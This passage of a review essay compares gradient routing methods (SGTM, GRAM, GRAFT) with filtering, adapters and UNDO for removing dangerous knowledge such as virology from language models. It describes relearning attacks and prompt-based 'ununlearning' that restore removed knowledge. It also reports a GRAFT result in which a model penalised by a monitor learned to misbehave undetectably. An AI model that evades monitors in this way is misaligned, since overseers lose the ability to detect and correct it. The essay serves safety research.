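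The first test used children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable, and models with 26 million parameters. The researchers retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic. The results are expressed as compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
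| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Retraining almost eliminated MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM was as robust to it as filtering, within the margin of error. The LoRA models had the lowest scores on removed topics, but they were also worse at general stories, so removal doesn't account for all of the difference. GRAM's output also stayed readable. Given a story opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside, the model wrote about a small alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots when it was off.

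Removal got somewhat harder with more topics. In tests with 4 to 20 removable topics, ratios on removed topics after retraining tended to rise as topics were added, ranging from about 0.71 to 0.84. Ratios on kept topics stayed at about 0.9, so the difference between having a module and lacking it became quite small.

In the more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code and about 40 million tokens from each of the four sensitive domains. They tested five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the domains it kept and on those it removed, and it resisted retraining about as well. Retraining reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

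But LoRA adapters on a filtered base model did about as well as GRAM. The base model never trained on the sensitive domains, so removing the adapters leaves an ordinary filtered model. In a smaller comparison at 200 million parameters, with a single run of each method, the adapters did better at removal, with a ratio of 0.61 on removed domains against 0.69 for GRAM. GRAM did better on the domain it kept, at 1.11 against 0.90. With full labels, a developer who only wants robust removal doesn't need gradient routing. GRAM's clearest advantage in this setting is that several modules can be on at once without harming one another, whereas LoRA models generally got worse with more than one adapter active. The test used only a small amount of sensitive data, and the researchers also suspect that adapters would struggle with a larger amount.

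### A small attack on larger models

The retraining in the 800-million-parameter test was very limited. The researchers used 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens, and repeated them up to 200 times. That is 1.3% of the text an ordinary model saw on the domain. Shilov and colleagues used up to 92 million tokens of biology on a smaller model, and O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens. The GRAM researchers describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data would partly restore the capability, as it would in a filtered model. Their result shows that GRAM and filtering are about equally robust to a small attack, but a larger attack might still reveal a difference between them.

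The researchers trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed domains fell for both methods, both before and after retraining. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge that general text can't supply.

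Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the protection as relatively harder and more expensive to bypass in larger models. That may be true, but every model got the same half a million tokens of retraining, while the original training data grew with the model. Those tokens amounted to over a fifth of the original text on a domain for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. As the researchers partly acknowledge, this relatively weaker attack would make larger models look more resistant even if their knowledge were no better separated. They also trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients. Because virology was the domain the model was meant to keep, this casts little doubt on the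 removal results.

### GRAM with half the labels missing

The case for GRAM is much stronger when labels are missing. The researchers hid half of all labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general data, so their base models trained on about 10 million tokens from each domain they were supposed to lack. GRAM worked well here only after the researchers shrank its modules to an eighth of their usual relative width.

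With every module off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60. Filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85, so half the text on a subject was enough for them to reach most of an ordinary model's performance. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

GRAM's result is the best evidence that gradient routing can do something filtering can't, and it comes from real scientific text instead of stories about trees. But the scores of 0.60 and 0.85 were measured before any retraining. ERA kept its lead over filtering after retraining with missing labels, though only in a 28-million-parameter story model and against an attack of 64 stories. GRAM's lead could plausibly survive a serious relearning attack too, but these scores don't show whether it would.

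## What does the reply leave unanswered?

Even if GRAM keeps its lead with missing labels under a serious relearning attack, developers still have to be willing to train their models this way. Their willingness depends mostly on cost, but several problems would remain even if gradient routing added no cost.

### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance a safety method loses, or the extra computing it needs, compared with ordinary training. In their 2024 summary of *Gradient Routing*, the researchers thought that too high an alignment tax was the most likely reason their approach would fail. Their concern came partly from ERA, which required them to choose which tokens to route, how much of the network to route them to, the learning rates and how to regularise the model. Even after careful tuning, the model lost a meaningful amount of general performance, and they thought that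 tuning a larger model might cost too much.

One reader was unsure whether methods of this kind could ever bring the tax below tenfold. Another pointed out that earlier modular networks had never caught on, because a network that shares all its parameters performs better. One of the researchers guessed there was a 40% chance that small changes could make the method much more stable and reduce its tax, and believed the other researchers were less optimistic.

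The compute penalty now looks far lower than tenfold, at least for small models. Shilov and colleagues give two figures for SGTM's penalty on general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment, 5% and 6%, so an ordinary model needs about 95% of SGTM's compute to predict general text equally well. Both filtered models predicted general text better than the ordinary model did, because all their compute went to the remaining subjects. SGTM's penalty relative to filtering is therefore somewhat more than 5% or 6%.

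In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, GRAM's compute ratio on general text was about 0.88 in the tests with 4 to 20 removable topics, somewhat lower than in the first test on children's stories. At 800 million parameters, the ratio was close to an ordinary model's. The difference may be because sensitive text made up 20% of the data in the tests that gave 0.88, but only about 1% of the larger models' data.

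GRAM can save computing if a developer wants several versions of a model. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, so producing the five versions in the 800-million-parameter test by filtering took five times as much computing as training a single model. GRAM produced all five in one run, and a developer can combine its four modules in 16 ways. The modules do add about 197 million parameters, which the developer has to store.

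The engineering effort is harder to quantify. The GRAM researchers warn that using the method in production would take significant work and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid. The method also still needs tuning. The researchers had to choose two probabilities that control what the core and the modules learn, as well as how much to oversample each sensitive domain, which they set at four times for Lisp and three times for the others.

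### Overlapping knowledge

Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a biological weapon. Wanted and unwanted capabilities that overlap in what they require are said to be entangled. *Gradient Routing* presents entanglement as a reason to use the method. If a developer filters out only text about weapons, the model may learn enough from general biology to fill the gap, and if the developer filters out all of biology, the model is useless to biologists. Routing could in principle isolate a smaller set of skills. But *Gradient Routing* acknowledges in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claims only that the method plausibly makes this trade-off more efficient.

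Their experiment with handwritten digits, where routing worked only alongside a penalty on the code, shows how strong entanglement can be even in a simple task. The table gives the average error when a fresh decoder redraws digits from the half of the autoencoder's code meant for 5 to 9. A successful split has a high error on 0 to 4 and a low error on 5 to 9. (In the first two rows, each group of digits had its own main decoder during training.)

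| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| All digits, routing, penalties on the code | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| All digits, routing, no penalties | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, no routing, penalty on the code | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Only 5–9, no routing, no penalty | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a penalty, leaving the digits 0 to 4 out of training worked fairly well even without routing. The penalty therefore seems to account for much of the result, probably by discouraging general features that help with any digit, which a developer would usually want to keep. In a similar experiment on photographs of 100 kinds of object, the split came with a significant loss of accuracy, and brief checks suggested that routing caused it.

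The researchers don't see this as a flaw specific to gradient routing. A 3 looks similar to an 8, so a network tends to learn the two together, and any method that separates them has to work against that tendency. They suspect that isolating a small fraction of the classes would be easier than separating one half from the other, but they didn't test this.

SGTM's Wikipedia experiment provides better evidence for the narrower claim. The weakly filtered model predicted text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science worse than an ordinary model did, although its training data still included those subjects. Removing biology had evidently reduced its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The SGTM model performed better on those subjects than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one. For the same performance on them, it was worse at biology than either, which is a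 better trade-off, although the comparison involved only two fairly crude filters and a small model.

GRAM's separate modules offer a different way around the problem, but a vaccine laboratory with access to the virology module gets the dangerous knowledge as well as the useful knowledge, so the developer has to decide whom to trust. For users without the module, the damage may be fairly narrow. In a token-by-token analysis, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a small set of specialist tokens. But the researchers didn't test whether a model without the virology module could still help with vaccines.

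### Putting the knowledge back

A user can still put deleted knowledge in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the model after removal, and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, their concern is that

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X).$$

In other words, with the right prompt, the second model behaves as if nobody had removed anything.

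Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a toy model that identifies a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, and a tiger as a cat that is big and striped. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can define a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but the model needs those concepts to recognise a zebra. This entanglement limits how much a developer can remove to stop users from reintroducing a concept. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect removal must be combined with filters on users' prompts and the model's answers, though they expect these filters to have limits too.

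*UnUnlearning* offers an argument without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have it too, and present their method as one of several layers of defence.

The problem may get worse as models become better at learning from a prompt. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues presented GRAM in an online post in July 2026, a reader asked whether it would remain useful once models could learn continually and rederive missing knowledge. The reply was that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both remain useful. To replace deleted virology knowledge, a user might have to feed the model millions of tokens. This would take computing power, and a developer who controls access to the model could monitor the text and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions.

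This answer is reasonable for models that people use through a company's servers, but it doesn't help once the weights are public, because nobody can then monitor the prompts. The reply also set continual learning aside and considered only knowledge in the prompt. If a model can work out the missing virology from the general biology it still has, there may be no suspicious prompt to flag. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give monitors more evidence. This helps only if the reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read.

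### Models that already exist

ERA, SGTM and GRAM all act during pretraining, so they can't remove anything from existing models. The *Gradient Routing* researchers tried various ways of applying ERA by fine-tuning and couldn't make it work. One of them suspected that it is too late once a model's way of representing concepts is set.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), by Schoepf and colleagues, comes closer to doing this after training. It starts with a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, that has been trained on some corrupted data. REM adds new parameters, redirects the effect of the corrupted data into them, and then removes them. According to Shilov and colleagues, it still works when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples. But undoing the effect of corrupted data on a classifier is a much narrower task than removing virology from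 a language model. One of the *Gradient Routing* researchers had the same reservation in 2024 about other methods for correcting a trained model.

Gradient routing can also control what a model learns after pretraining. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published a method for this called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). It freezes the pretrained model and adds two sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. During reinforcement learning, an imperfect monitor checks each attempt at a task. If the monitor flags unwanted behaviour, only the forget adapter learns from that attempt; otherwise both adapters do. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by evading it.

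GRAFT worked well on a model with 8 billion parameters. Deletion reduced the unwanted behaviour from up to 38% of attempts to nearly zero, while the model kept an improvement of about 16 percentage points on the intended task. When the researchers instead penalised every attempt that the monitor flagged, the model learned to misbehave in a way the monitor couldn't detect, and did so about 26% of the time. A version of GRAFT for supervised fine-tuning also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest test of gradient routing so far.

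This is strong evidence that gradient routing can keep a model from learning bad habits late in training. It shows little about whether the method can remove dangerous knowledge, because deleting the adapter removes only what the adapter learned. The frozen base model keeps everything it learned in pretraining, including any virology.

### Small models and indirect measurements

None of these pretraining experiments went beyond 5 billion parameters, and the GRAM researchers say they haven't verified whether the trends continue at frontier scale. SGTM's models were much smaller, and Shilov and colleagues list other ways their experiment was simpler than the real problem. Biology probably made up a larger share of the training text than truly dangerous material would. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which only some parts of the network process each token.

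The pretraining results also rely on loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions, let alone on a realistic dangerous task. Loss usually predicts task performance well, as the GRAM researchers point out, but it is an average over many tokens, so a model could become much worse at predicting virology papers and still supply the one step an attacker is missing. It could also lose a crucial skill with only a small rise in loss.

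Another unknown is what happens after pretraining, when developers train a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that this could either strengthen or erode the separation between the core and the modules. For example, if the developer leaves the virology module on during this stage, the core might learn to depend on it, or pick up some of its knowledge from the model's own answers. Without experiments, this is speculation, but a developer would need to know whether the separation lasts before relying on the method.

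### Two rivals

Lee and colleagues, who included several of the *Gradient Routing* researchers, developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), a method that does work on existing models. It relies on distillation, training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. A fresh network trained this way doesn't acquire the other model's hidden abilities.

UNDO first applies an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model stops showing the unwanted capability. It then damages a copy of this suppressed model by shrinking its parameters and adding random noise $N$:

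$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Finally, it repairs the copy by distilling the suppressed model into it. If $\alpha$ is 0, the copy is undamaged and keeps all its hidden knowledge. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the copy is a fresh random network. Higher values of $\alpha$ generally make the result more robust but also make the repair take longer.

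In the experiments on Korean and arithmetic, the strongest setting was as robust to relearning as perfect filtering, and used 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train a filtered model from scratch. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The rest can stay unlabelled because the copy learns from the suppressed model's predictions, not directly from the text. The copy learns little Korean from a Korean document if the suppressed model can't predict Korean. The weak point is the unlearning step, because the copy also inherits any damage it did to wanted abilities.

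The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's average score on the MMLU exam was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. UNDO also takes a lot of compute for a new model, because the developer has to do a full training run and then most of another, whereas SGTM's compute penalty was 5% or 6%. The difference matters less if the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to make a smaller version.

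The other rival is a finer form of data filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. It labelled individual tokens and ignored the model's predictions of medical tokens during training. In one version, it also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. The rest of each document stayed in the training data.

With placeholders, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They got slightly worse at biology, as one would expect from entanglement, but not at more distant subjects. Undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU.

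Token filtering needs a label for every token in the training data, but a small classifier can supply these labels. The researchers' classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the filter still worked. When they added more errors at random, the filter quickly became less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, because a large enough model can learn the subjects it should know from what is left. In the experiments, though, more aggressive filtering lowered performance on everything else.

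Gradient routing may have an advantage where good labels are hard to get. The labels for token filtering ultimately came from AI models far more capable than the ones being trained, and the researchers note that such a labeler is harder to find when the model being trained is itself near the frontier. They suggest gradient routing as one way to work with a few weak labels. The main experiments on SGTM and GRAM compared those methods with document filtering, not with token filtering or UNDO, so they don't settle whether gradient routing would do better.
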